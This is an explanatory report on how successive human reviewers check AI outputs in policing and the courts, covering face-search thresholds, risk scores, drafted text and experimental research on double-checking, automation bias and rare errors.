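# Human checks on AI outputs in policing and the courts: how several stages of verification work and what they catch

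## Where AI outputs enter police and court decisions, and who checks them

Police forces and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to suggest whose face a camera has recorded, to pick wanted people out of a crowd, to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, and to draft reports and legal documents. In most of these uses, a person decides what to do with the AI output. The usual safeguard, which is a legal duty in some places, is a series of human checks before the output affects anyone. A check is a point at which someone must accept, reject or correct the output, or a decision based on it, before it goes further. The person who carries out a check is the reviewer, who may be an analyst, a detective or a judge.

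### Four kinds of AI output

A suggested match is a possible identity for an unknown face or fingerprint. Investigators who have a picture of an unnamed suspect can compare it with photographs of people the police already know. In the United Kingdom they use the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million images of people in custody. Forces run around 25,000 face searches a month against it, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. The pictures they submit come from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media.

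Live facial recognition makes the same kind of comparison in the street. Cameras scan passers-by, software compares each face with a watchlist of wanted people, and officers nearby receive an alert when it finds a possible match. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using it by March 2026. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) announced in November that they would start using it too, first in Bath on the 25th of that month, with equipment on loan from South Wales.

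A risk score is an estimate of what someone will do. Many US courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. *How the PSA Works*, from the US pretrial reform project APPR, explains that the tool uses nine facts about the defendant, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. It gives points for each and converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the likelihood of missing court and one for the likelihood of a new arrest. A separate flag marks a raised likelihood of arrest for a violent offence. The definition of AI in *AI in our Justice System* (Adams Bhatti, 2025), a report for the British law reform charity JUSTICE, is broad enough to include rules-based algorithms like this one, though some people would hesitate to call arithmetic with fixed weights AI. The judge who receives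 the score faces much the same problem whether or not the tool counts as AI.

The newest kind of AI output is drafted text. An officer writing up an incident or a lawyer preparing a court filing can ask a chatbot for a first draft and receive fluent paragraphs with facts, quotations and references to earlier cases. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) warns that staff often bring such general-purpose tools into casework informally, so no procurement decision triggers a review. A supervisor may then sign off a document without knowing that it contains AI output.

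### How a face search works

A face search starts from a probe image, the picture of the unknown person. Software finds the face in it and converts its features into a list of numbers, called a template. Developers train a neural network to do this conversion using very large collections of photographs, adjusting it so that templates of the same person become more alike and templates of different people become less alike. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains the training more fully. In a search, the software compares the probe's template with the template of every photograph in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. The highest-scoring photographs form the candidate list.

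The ranking does not show whether the unknown person is in the database, because some photograph always comes first. If the police have never photographed the person in the probe image, every candidate is a look-alike and therefore a false positive, meaning an output that wrongly points to a person, object or event.

Agencies can limit this by setting a threshold, a score below which the software returns no candidates. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example of eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. Without a threshold, a reviewer may have to look at all eight, but a threshold of 3.0 leaves only the first. The system's owner sets the threshold, which Grother treats as a policy decision.

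The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software behind the Police National Database, shows the downside of the choice. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photos were among roughly 180,000 reference images and 3,914 for people whose photos were not. Without a threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The results with a threshold were as follows.

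| Threshold | Person in the database: search missed them | Person not in the database: search returned someone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Suppose police run 1,000 searches at these rates, and they hold photographs of only 500 of the people they search for. At a threshold of 0.90, they miss about 40 of those 500, and none of the searches for the other 500 returns a stranger's photograph. At 0.70, they miss one, but 163 searches return at least one stranger's photograph. A low threshold therefore shifts work and risk from the software to the reviewers, who have to rule those strangers out.

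Police forces have reasons to want a low match threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces successfully pressed to use a system with known biases after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office says that searches at the setting police use succeed over 99% of the time when the right person is in the database. On the laboratory's figures, that suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, if there is one. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% in searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

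These percentages do not carry over directly to a real investigation. The test used sharp photographs of cooperative volunteers, and a still from a shop camera is usually much worse. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, which gives the software more chances to find a close look-alike. NIST has observed that non-matching faces tend to score higher as databases grow. A reviewer also cannot read the score as a probability, because each algorithm has its own scale. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that even a stated confidence level may not correspond to the actual chance that the match is correct.

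*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) presents a way to better detect when the person in a probe image is missing from the database. It uses the several photographs that many databases hold of each person. If the top candidate is the person in the probe image, that candidate's other photographs should also rank high, whereas a chance look-alike may resemble the probe in only one picture. The paper trains a classifier on those ranks.

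### A typical series of checks

Agencies arrange their checks differently, and not every case goes through all of them. When a face match leads to a prosecution, these reviewers typically check it, in roughly this order.

| Reviewer | What they see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The probe image and the candidate list | A search on an unusable image; any candidate who does not resemble the person |
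| Second analyst | The probe image and the candidate the first analyst chose | That candidate |
| Investigator | The approved match and the rest of the case: witnesses, alibis, records | The pursuit of the suspect |
| Supervisor | The match or the case file, with a colleague's conclusion | The release of the match, or an arrest |
| Prosecutor | The file the police hand over | The charge |
| Judge | A written application for a warrant; later, the evidence and arguments of both sides | The warrant, detention before trial, or the use of weak evidence |
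| Defence | What the prosecution discloses | Nothing directly, but it can challenge the match in court |
| Appeal court | The record of the trial | The conviction, often after the person has served time |

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) describes the early steps in unusual detail. Under the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), a specialist analyst first decides whether the probe image is good enough to search. The analyst then compares it with each candidate by eye, checking features such as the hairline, ears, scars and tattoos. The detective who requested the search runs a background check on any possible match, other analysts review the match, and the analyst's supervisor gives final approval. The detective receives a formal report only after that approval, with the probe image and a notice that the match alone does not amount to probable cause, the degree of suspicion that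 US law requires for an arrest. Under an earlier procedure, the NYPD's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), the unit also puts the search results in the case file, where the detective can look at them. In the shorter British process, a trained operator assesses the images from the national database and passes any confirmed match to the investigating officer, who looks at it again alongside the other evidence.

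The analysts who review the output first see the most of what the software produced but know the least about the crime. The investigator is usually the first reviewer who can ask where the suspect was at the time. Prosecutors and judges come later and rely on what the police have written. A judge may read only one sentence about a match in a warrant application, when the analyst had a list of candidates.

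Fewer people review other AI outputs. Under the College of Policing's *Terminology*, guidance from the professional body for police in England and Wales, an "engagement officer" decides whether to approach the person after a live alert, with help from the system's operator if needed. The judge is the main reviewer of a risk score, which software calculates because APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids assessors to work it out by hand. Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a Californian court guide, describes how the judge weighs the score together with the prosecution and defence arguments and the defendant's circumstances. When AI drafts a text, the person who asked for it checks it first, and any later check depends on whether a supervisor, an opposing lawyer or a judge reads it closely.

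### What counts as a good check

The basic measure of a check is its catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs sent to a reviewer that the reviewer stops or corrects. If an analyst receives 100 suggested matches, 20 of which point to the wrong person, and rejects 15 of those 20, the catch rate is 75%. The analyst may also reject some of the 80 correct matches. Rejecting a correct output is called a wrongful override. The catch rate means little on its own, because an analyst who rejected all 100 matches would score 100% but be of no use to an investigation.

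Both measures concern outputs that somebody receives. If a wanted person walks past a camera and the software fails to raise an alert, a reviewer has no output to check. The College of Policing calls this a false negative or missed alert.

Low catch rates have more than one cause. The best known is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to overlook or discount evidence against it. The Federation of American Scientists suspects it in some of the wrongful arrests that have followed face searches in the United States. But a careful and sceptical reviewer can also pass a wrong match because the two people look very alike. The federation points out that the software tends to make mistakes on hard cases, which people also get wrong. Warning reviewers not to trust the machine too much may help with automation bias, but it will not make them better at telling similar faces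 apart.

### Reviewing an output and verifying it

People use "check" to mean either reviewing or verifying. Reviewing an output means judging whether it looks acceptable, for example, whether the faces seem alike, the report reads well, or the score is about what one would expect given the person's record. Verifying it means testing it against other evidence to find out whether it is true. An investigator can verify a face match by establishing where the suspect was at the time of the crime, and an officer can verify a drafted report by comparing it with the recording it summarises.

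An analyst's comparison of faces is a stronger check than a glance at the software's score, because the analyst goes back to the original image. But the software listed the candidate because of a resemblance, so an analyst who finds the same resemblance has learned little about whether this is the same person. For that the police need corroboration, meaning evidence that links the person to the crime and doesn't derive from the AI output or from the likeness that produced it.

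The gap between reading an output and verifying it is wider still for drafted text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, sometimes produce false information, known as hallucination, and Adams Bhatti notes that inaccurate AI outputs can still convince readers. Careful reading is therefore a poor way to catch such errors. The Council on Criminal Justice defines meaningful human oversight as review with access to information, sufficient time, training, authority to override, documentation and accountability. These all help a reviewer who wants to verify something, but a reviewer could have them all and still only read the draft through.

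How far an output can be verified depends on what kind it is. A face match is either right or wrong, but the police cannot always find out which. A live alert is also either right or wrong, and an officer can ask the person who they are, but has little time to check. A legal citation is easier to verify than either, because anyone with access to a law library can look up whether the case exists and whether it supports the point. Other faults in a draft are harder to find, because a summary that leaves out something important may contain no false sentence to look up.

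A risk score for one person has no answer of this kind. A PSA score of 5 out of 6 for missing court places a defendant in a group whose members miss court more often than people with lower scores. Some people in any such group will attend every hearing, so a defendant who does was not necessarily scored wrongly. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether they would have attended. A reviewer can still verify the inputs, because APPR requires the report to show the result for each of the nine factors, and a judge or defence lawyer can compare the listed convictions and missed hearings with court records. Researchers can test the forecast only across many defendants, by counting how often people with each score fail to appear. A catch rate in the strict sense therefore can't be measured for risk scores, except for mistakes in the inputs or the arithmetic. When a judge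 departs from a score, the outcome of that one case can't show whether the judge or the score was right.

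## How much protection a second or third check adds

When one reviewer misses too many errors, the obvious remedy is to add another reviewer. The EU's AI Act, for example, includes a two-person rule for some biometric identifications. How much a second or third reviewer helps depends on whether they catch errors the earlier reviewers missed, and on how many correct outputs the reviewers reject in total.

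### Independent checks

Suppose a wrong AI output has to get past several reviewers, any one of whom can stop it. Write d1, d2, d3 and so on for their catch rates. If the checks are independent, the share of errors that survives all of them is:

(1 − d1) × (1 − d2) × (1 − d3) × …

A check is independent if its chance of missing an error does not depend on whether earlier checks missed it. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of people who each catch 70% of errors. If three such people independently review 100 wrong matches in turn, the first misses 30, the second misses 9 of those 30, and the third misses about 3 of those 9. One reviewer therefore catches 70% of the errors, two catch 91% and three catch 97.3%.

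These figures also depend on what happens when reviewers disagree. If a unit drops a match only when both analysts reject it, two independent analysts who each catch 70% of errors together stop 49% of them, fewer than either would alone.

Multiplying the failure rates of successive checks is a method from engineering, where a spare component takes over if the main one fails. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) argue in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that this method suits machine parts better than people. People, unlike machine parts, may put in less effort when they know that someone else is doing the same job.

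### Errors that everyone finds hard

Two reviewers can work carefully and independently and still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose there are 100 wrong matches, half of them easy to spot and half hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The first reviewer catches 45 easy errors and 5 hard ones, or half the total. Of the 50 that remain, 45 are hard, so a second reviewer of the same ability catches only 9. A third catches 4 or 5 of the remaining 41.

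| Number of reviewers | Errors caught if the checks are independent | Errors caught if half are easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 50% |
| Two | 75% | 59% |
| Three | 87.5% | about 64% |

The reviewers' errors are correlated. The first reviewer would have done no better than the second with the same 50 matches, so an agency that looked only at the second reviewer's 18% catch rate might wrongly conclude that this person was careless.

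Faces vary in this way. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, asked separate groups of Londoners whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. In a pilot test, the share of people who judged a pair correctly ranged from 23% for the hardest pair to 97% for the easiest. One group's average rating of a pair closely predicted another group's, with correlations of around 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Any two analysts would agree less closely, because averaging over a group smooths out individual differences. But a look-alike who fools one analyst is still more likely than most to fool the next.

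The software's similarity scores matched people's ratings less closely. The correlation was about 0.5 for photographs of the same person. It was lower for photographs of different people, but that figure is very uncertain because there were only 16 such pairs. The weaker match suggests that one person comparing faces can add something to the software's result, and that a second person doing the same comparison adds less. But Mueller and colleagues cite experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which people and software were likely to go wrong on the same pairs, which supports the Federation of American Scientists' point about hard cases.

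A different kind of check avoids much of this problem. Confirming an alibi, for example, is no harder when two people look alike. Suppose an investigator exposes half of all wrong matches by finding out where the suspect was, however strong the likeness. In the example above, the investigator would catch 25 of the 50 wrong matches that the first analyst missed, while a second analyst would catch 9. Together, the first analyst and the investigator would catch 75% of wrong matches, the same share as two independent checks that each catch half.

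### What an extra check costs

Each extra reviewer also overrides some correct outputs. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer catches half the errors but overrides 5% of the correct outputs. The reviewer fixes 25 errors and turns about 48 correct outputs into wrong ones. If every mistake counts equally, the check makes things worse, because it raises the number of wrong results from 50 to about 73.

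Each further reviewer adds less protection but has similar drawbacks. The table shows the results if each new reviewer sees only the outputs that earlier reviewers accepted, has the same two rates and works independently.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected for each error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 48 | 1.9 |
| Second | 12.5 | 45 | 3.6 |
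| Third | 6 | 43 | 6.9 |

The number of correct outputs rejected for each error caught rises because fewer errors are left to find, but there are almost as many correct outputs to reject. Correlated errors raise it further. If half the errors are easy and half hard, as in the earlier example, the second reviewer catches only 4 or 5 of the remaining 25 and still rejects 45 correct outputs, about ten for each error caught.

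Whether that is too much depends on the harm each mistake does. When a reviewer wrongly overrides a face match, the police lose a lead. They still have the probe image and can look for the suspect by other means, although some crimes will go unsolved and a dangerous person may stay free. A missed false positive can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, and Mueller and colleagues note that such errors can end in wrongful imprisonment. The police often lose the real lead as well, because they are pursuing the wrong person.

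An agency can roughly estimate whether each reviewer is worthwhile by deciding how much worse a missed false positive is than a lost lead. If it considers a missed false positive ten times as bad, all three reviewers in the table are worth having, leaving aside their salaries. If it considers a missed false positive only twice as bad, the first reviewer is barely worthwhile and the other two do more harm than good. Cymek takes a similar view of inspection in general, that a second person is most useful where a miss has far more serious consequences than a false alarm and less useful where the two are about equally serious.

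### Sharing responsibility

People tend to put less effort into a task when they share responsibility for it. Psychologists call this social loafing, and in experiments people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined in. Most research on checking comes from laboratory tasks outside policing, often with students as the reviewers. This research can show how people react to a fellow reviewer, but its catch rates don't apply to a police unit.

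In the 2016 experiment by Cymek and colleagues, 36 people ran the simulated control room of a chemical plant. They did three jobs at once, including comparing an automated system's diagnoses with the raw data. Some believed that they alone were responsible for this check. Others believed that the person at the next workstation was doing it too and that only the pair's joint result would count. Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people who shared the job checked 85. When the researchers counted a diagnosis as checked if either partner had checked it, the pairs checked 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone.

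That experiment measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught, because the automated system never failed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) used a similar task in which the system did fail. People who shared the monitoring individually found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and again the pairs did no better than one person. Other pairs expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards. Their members checked about as much as people working alone, and together they found more failures than one person.

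The feedback result matters for how an agency records its checks. If a file shows only that the unit approved a match, nobody can tell which reviewers looked carefully. Recording each reviewer's verdict and reasons at least makes individual feedback possible.

Adding more people may make loafing worse. Cymek and colleagues describe Sagan's 2004 theoretical model, in which each new person lowers everyone's individual reliability by about 15%. In the model, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse. The 15% is an assumption, so the model doesn't show how many reviewers are too many for a face match.

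*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies of aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. None showed that two people detected errors better than one. Later experiments on people who check one after the other, as police reviewers usually do, had more encouraging results.

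### Knowing the first verdict

Psychologists call a check blind when the second reviewer doesn't know what the first one decided. Some forensic laboratories use blind verification for fingerprints. Cymek and Manzey compared blind and non-blind checks in 2022, in experiments that Cymek later summarised. Participants inspected the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks, either alone or as one of two inspectors in sequence.

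In the blind version, neither inspector made less effort than people working alone. In the other version, the second inspector could see the results of a first inspector who was almost always right. These second inspectors checked much less and missed more defects than people working alone, and they didn't use the time they saved to do more of their other work. Even so, pairs in both versions found more defects than single inspectors.

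Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 grainy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, which appeared in only nine images in each block of 80. They had to move a small window across each image to bring it into focus, which let Cymek record where they looked and for how long. The program discouraged them from taking too long.

In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspectors did not see the first inspectors' marks. People working alone found 3.6 of the nine targets, first inspectors found 4.5 and second inspectors found 4.1. These differences could be due to chance. Pairs found 6.4 targets, or 71%. Multiplying the two inspectors' miss rates predicts about 73% for independent checks, so these checks were close to independent. One likely reason is that every target was the same letter. Face matches vary much more in difficulty,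 so two analysts comparing faces should fall further below the rate predicted by this calculation.

The second experiment, with 57 people, let the second inspectors see marks that they believed a colleague had made. Cymek had scripted the marks so that they were all correct for three blocks, and the imaginary colleague then missed all nine targets in the last block. The results below are for that block, except for false alarms, which were counted over the whole experiment.

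| | Targets found, out of nine | False alarms in 320 images |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector, who saw the marks | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Pair | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. The difference between second inspectors and people working alone was not significant. Seeing the marks may have made second inspectors a little quicker and much less willing to add their own, but they still found almost as many targets as people working alone. Pairs again found far more targets than one person. They also raised more false alarms, as they did in the blind experiment, where pairs averaged 3.0 false alarms and single inspectors 1.6.

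In Cymek's experiments, the scripted colleague overlooked targets but never marked anything that wasn't a target. The second inspectors could therefore add missed targets, but they never had to reject a mistaken finding. A second police analyst who receives a suggested match must reject it if it is wrong, and the experiments didn't measure how often people catch that kind of error.

Comparing these studies suggests that knowing the first reviewer's verdict weakens a second check most when the first reviewer has a record of being right and the second has other work to do. Both conditions are likely for a busy supervisor who approves matches from a trusted analyst. Cymek describes a proofreading experiment in which second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. In a test of finding cracks in copper, telling second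 inspectors that their colleague was very experienced made no difference, perhaps because they could see that the colleague was finding only 66% of the defects.

The first check may also be done by a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects on circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked. The robot found 91 of the 96 defects and missed five near the end. People working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, and people working alone found 4.2. Both groups looked at almost all of each board. The researchers suspect that people who followed the robot paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a log showing that a reviewer opened every image would not prove that the reviewer had examined them.

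Working side by side can also weaken a check. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people in pairs looked for trains on the wrong route. They were more accurate when they checked independently than together.

Independent checks are hard to achieve in practice. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's words or actions had influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. The review recommends that the second nurse go back to the original order before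 hearing the first nurse's conclusion.

Blind checking also has a drawback. Cymek cites a Dutch study of breast screening in which two radiologists read the same images. When the second radiologist could not see the first reading, detection was slightly better, but there were slightly more false alarms. In Cymek's own experiments, pairs did about equally well with and without the marks.

Two people can catch more errors than one, even when the second knows the first person's verdict, as long as one person alone would miss many errors and the second still searches for them. The advantage shrinks when a careful person could catch nearly all the errors alone, or when each relies on the other to find them.

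### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are uncommon, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Targets are rarer still in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, appearing in well below 1% of cases according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

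The effect also appears when people compare pairs of face photographs. Mueller and colleagues cite a study by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed about a quarter of the mismatches when half the pairs showed different people, and nearly half when only a tenth did.

Professional experience doesn't seem to protect people from missing fake IDs when fakes are rare. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, showed photographs beside identity cards to 24 people who had worked in ID screening and 54 who had not. Both groups were more likely to accept a fake ID when fakes were rare. With so few professionals, a modest benefit of experience could have gone unnoticed.

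The two main explanations for why people miss rare things are that they stop searching too soon because they usually find nothing, or that they come to need stronger evidence before reporting one. Research on faces favours the second. When almost every pair matches, a reviewer starts to put differences down to age, lighting or a new haircut. Extra time and warnings about errors have not fixed this in face experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in other visual searches, including having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback, an approach related to planting test errors, raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

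The effect is less certain when people have AI advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gave 78 people an AI system's verdict on each pair of faces and varied whether 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs showed different people. Accuracy did not change significantly, though people were more inclined to call pairs a match when mismatches were rare. The 10% and 5% conditions contained only four and two mismatched pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference in accuracy.

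Feedback may explain some of the disagreement. Papesh and Goldinger told participants whether their decisions were right, and Kokje and colleagues did not. Weatherford's group had earlier found that feedback made people accept even more fake IDs when fakes were rare. The promise of individual feedback did stop people loafing in the 2018 monitoring experiment, but those participants expected an assessment of their work afterwards. When feedback comes after every decision and nearly all the outputs are correct, people mostly learn that accepting is the right answer.

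The low-prevalence effect differs between stages in a series of checks. An analyst with a candidate list sees mostly wrong people, since at most one person on it can be the person in the probe image. The analyst therefore risks missing the right one, and Weatherford and colleagues found that people rejected more genuine IDs when genuine ones were rare. By the time a supervisor sees a match, the analysts have removed many of the false positives. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 5.0% of the outputs that reach the first reviewer are wrong, compared with 2.7% for the second and 1.4% for the third. When early reviewers catch more errors, later reviewers have fewer to find and may also become worse at finding them.

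## The first check on a face match: comparing the faces

The first person to review a face match usually has to compare photographs of strangers. People recognise friends easily, even in poor pictures, but *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports that the average person gets 10% to 30% of comparisons wrong in standard tests with unfamiliar faces. A police candidate list is harder than most such tests because the software picks the people in the database who look most like the person in the probe image.

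Most experiments on this check tested volunteers with no training in comparing faces. The results probably apply to an officer who runs an occasional search. They apply less well to specialist facial examiners, who compare faces for much of their working day and sometimes give evidence in court about their comparisons.

### The steps of a comparison

The analyst first decides whether the probe image is good enough. Software can return a full candidate list even when the face is blurred or half hidden by a hood, and that list may look no different from one based on a sharp photograph. Training doesn't fully make up for a bad picture. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier research in which specialist examiners' expertise showed most clearly when they had good photographs and plenty of time.

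The analyst then compares the probe image with each candidate. Every candidate generally resembles the probe, so differences are more informative than similarities. For each difference, the analyst has to decide whether age, weight, lighting, expression or camera angle could explain it. A new haircut is easy to explain, but a differently shaped ear is not, unless the picture is too poor to show the ear properly. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, recommend looking at candidates one at a time, which discourages people from choosing whoever looks most like the probe.

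The person in the probe image may not be on the candidate list at all, and Stewart and Kukucka suggest reminding analysts of this before they start. They compare the list with a police line-up, in which a witness sees one suspect among several people whom the police know to be innocent. If the witness picks one of the others, the police know the choice is wrong. A candidate list normally includes nobody known to be innocent, so anyone the analyst picks becomes a suspect. Stewart and Kukucka propose adding people who could not have committed the crime, such as look-alikes who had died before it.

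Finally, the analyst records a conclusion and the reasons for it. In a forensic procedure called linear sequential unmasking, the analyst does this before seeing the software's scores or anything else that might sway the comparison. The analyst may change the conclusion afterwards but has to document the change. If "probably not" becomes "probably" after the analyst sees a high score, a supervisor or defence lawyer can see how much of the opinion was based on the faces.

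Many people who run facial recognition searches have had no training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report that found only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training. Across seven federal agencies, untrained staff had run nearly 60,000 searches.

### Choosing from a candidate list

White and colleagues built their test from real passport searches. The Australian passport office uses face recognition to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The researchers searched for applicants among more than a million passport photographs and showed participants the eight closest results for each one. In half the lists, they replaced one look-alike with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't there.

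In the first experiment, 36 students judged 45% of the lists for adult faces correctly, and did worse with teenagers and children. In the second, 48 untrained people were right 47.6% of the time, compared with 48.1% for 24 passport staff who checked such lists at work and 69.1% for 7 specialist examiners. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but missed every fraud.

Practice alone did not seem to help the passport staff, who checked about 60 lists a day. Long-serving staff did no better than recent recruits, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

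The specialists missed the applicant about as often as everyone else, but they picked the wrong person much less often. In policing, picking the wrong person puts someone innocent under suspicion. But the study included only seven specialists, and it can't show whether training had made them better or whether people with a talent for faces had ended up in the job. White and colleagues recommend testing staff and selecting those who do well, because large differences between individuals persist across tests.

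The test was harder than police work in some ways, because participants had 18 seconds for each list in the second experiment and about two thirds of the faces belonged to children, teenagers or young adults. It was also easier in some ways, because passport photographs are sharp and posed and there were only eight candidates. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) describes a 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues in which both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the lists grew longer.

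The software in the passport study is now out of date. In a benchmark published in 2014, it put the right person among the top eight about 90% of the time, and White and colleagues estimated that errors by the people checking its results would halve that figure in practice. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test, the right person came first in nearly every search when the database contained them. Better software doesn't make people better at comparing faces, and it may give them closer look-alikes to rule out when the right person is missing. In an older experiment, researchers compiled lists of ten faces themselves, and people made errors on about 30% of the lists. White and colleagues attributed the higher error rate in their own test partly to the age of the photographs and partly to the software's ability to find look-alikes in a huge database.

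### Scores and background details

Many systems show the analyst more than photographs, such as a score for each candidate and details from police records. Stewart and Kukucka tested how both influenced 149 American adults acting as facial examiners. Each person saw two probe images from real investigations, with three candidates for each. As far as the researchers knew, none of the candidates was the person in the probe.

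In one task, the candidates had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other task, one candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one was already in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the military. The researchers assigned these details at random.

The scores changed how similar people thought the faces were. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the similarity of the candidate with a score of 98 at an average of 4.2, compared with 3.6 for the candidate with 90 and 3.2 for the one with 84. But the scores did not affect whom they picked. Of the 110 people who named someone, 38 chose the candidate with the highest score, 35 the middle one and 37 the lowest. In fingerprint searches, by contrast, examiners more often declared a match to whichever print came first on the list.

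The background details had only a weak effect on similarity ratings but a strong one on choices. Of the 84 people who named someone in that task, 43 chose the man with similar convictions, 22 the man in prison and 19 the man who had served in the military. The man in prison had a perfect alibi, and Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some of the people who chose him noticed that he had been in prison but not when.

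The experiment can't show that background details are more dangerous than scores, because the faces were all white in the score task and all Black in the background task. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another ethnicity harder to compare. Participants also paid poor attention. After the tasks, only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on six simple statements about what they had seen. Still, none of the candidates in either task was the right person, yet 74% of participants named somebody in the score task and 57% did so in the background task.

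An investigator needs to know a candidate's prison dates and earlier convictions. But if the analyst has already relied on them, the match is no longer based on the face alone, and the investigator may count the same record again as support for the match. This risk is particularly high for forces that search custody photographs, because every candidate has some police history.

### Reviewing the software's verdict

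Some systems compare two faces and output "same person" or "different people", and a human operator then confirms or rejects the result. Passport gates at airports work this way, and an analyst who reviews one proposed match has a task similar to the operator's. For policing, the most serious error is a wrong "same person" result.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed students 210 pairs of faces with labels meant to resemble a computer's verdicts. The labels were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. Only 15 pairs showed different people. The researchers told one group of 30 students to ignore the labels, and another group of 30 to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The table gives the share of pairs each group judged correctly.

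| Pair and label | Told to ignore labels | Told to check carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, labelled "same" | 81% | 85% |
| Same person, "unresolved" | 76% | 74% |
| Same person, labelled "different" | 72% | 66% |
| Different people, labelled "different" | 69% | 70% |
| Different people, "unresolved" | 63% | 69% |
| Different people, labelled "same" | 61% | 48% |

The last row shows the catch rate for false positives. Students who were checking the labels caught 48% of the wrong "same" labels, but they judged 69% of different-person pairs correctly when the label gave no answer, so the wrong labels made them less accurate. Students who tried to ignore the labels were still influenced by them, but less.

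In a third experiment, all the labels in the first two thirds of the test were correct, and students got feedback on their answers at the start. In the last third, students were 39 percentage points less accurate on pairs showing different people when the label was wrong than when it was right. Each student saw only one such wrongly labelled pair, so the figure is rough. The result is consistent with the inspection experiments, in which people checked less when the inspector before them was almost always right.

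A label could impair people's judgments by distracting them from the faces, which would make them worse at telling who is who, or by changing how much resemblance they need to see before they answer "same". Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tried to distinguish between these explanations. They gave 376 lay volunteers in Maryland a booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces and analysed the answers of the 343 who had also judged two easy pairs of celebrities correctly. Some volunteers saw no labels. The rest saw a "same" or "different" label on each pair, supposedly from a computer or another person, but the labels were no more accurate than chance.

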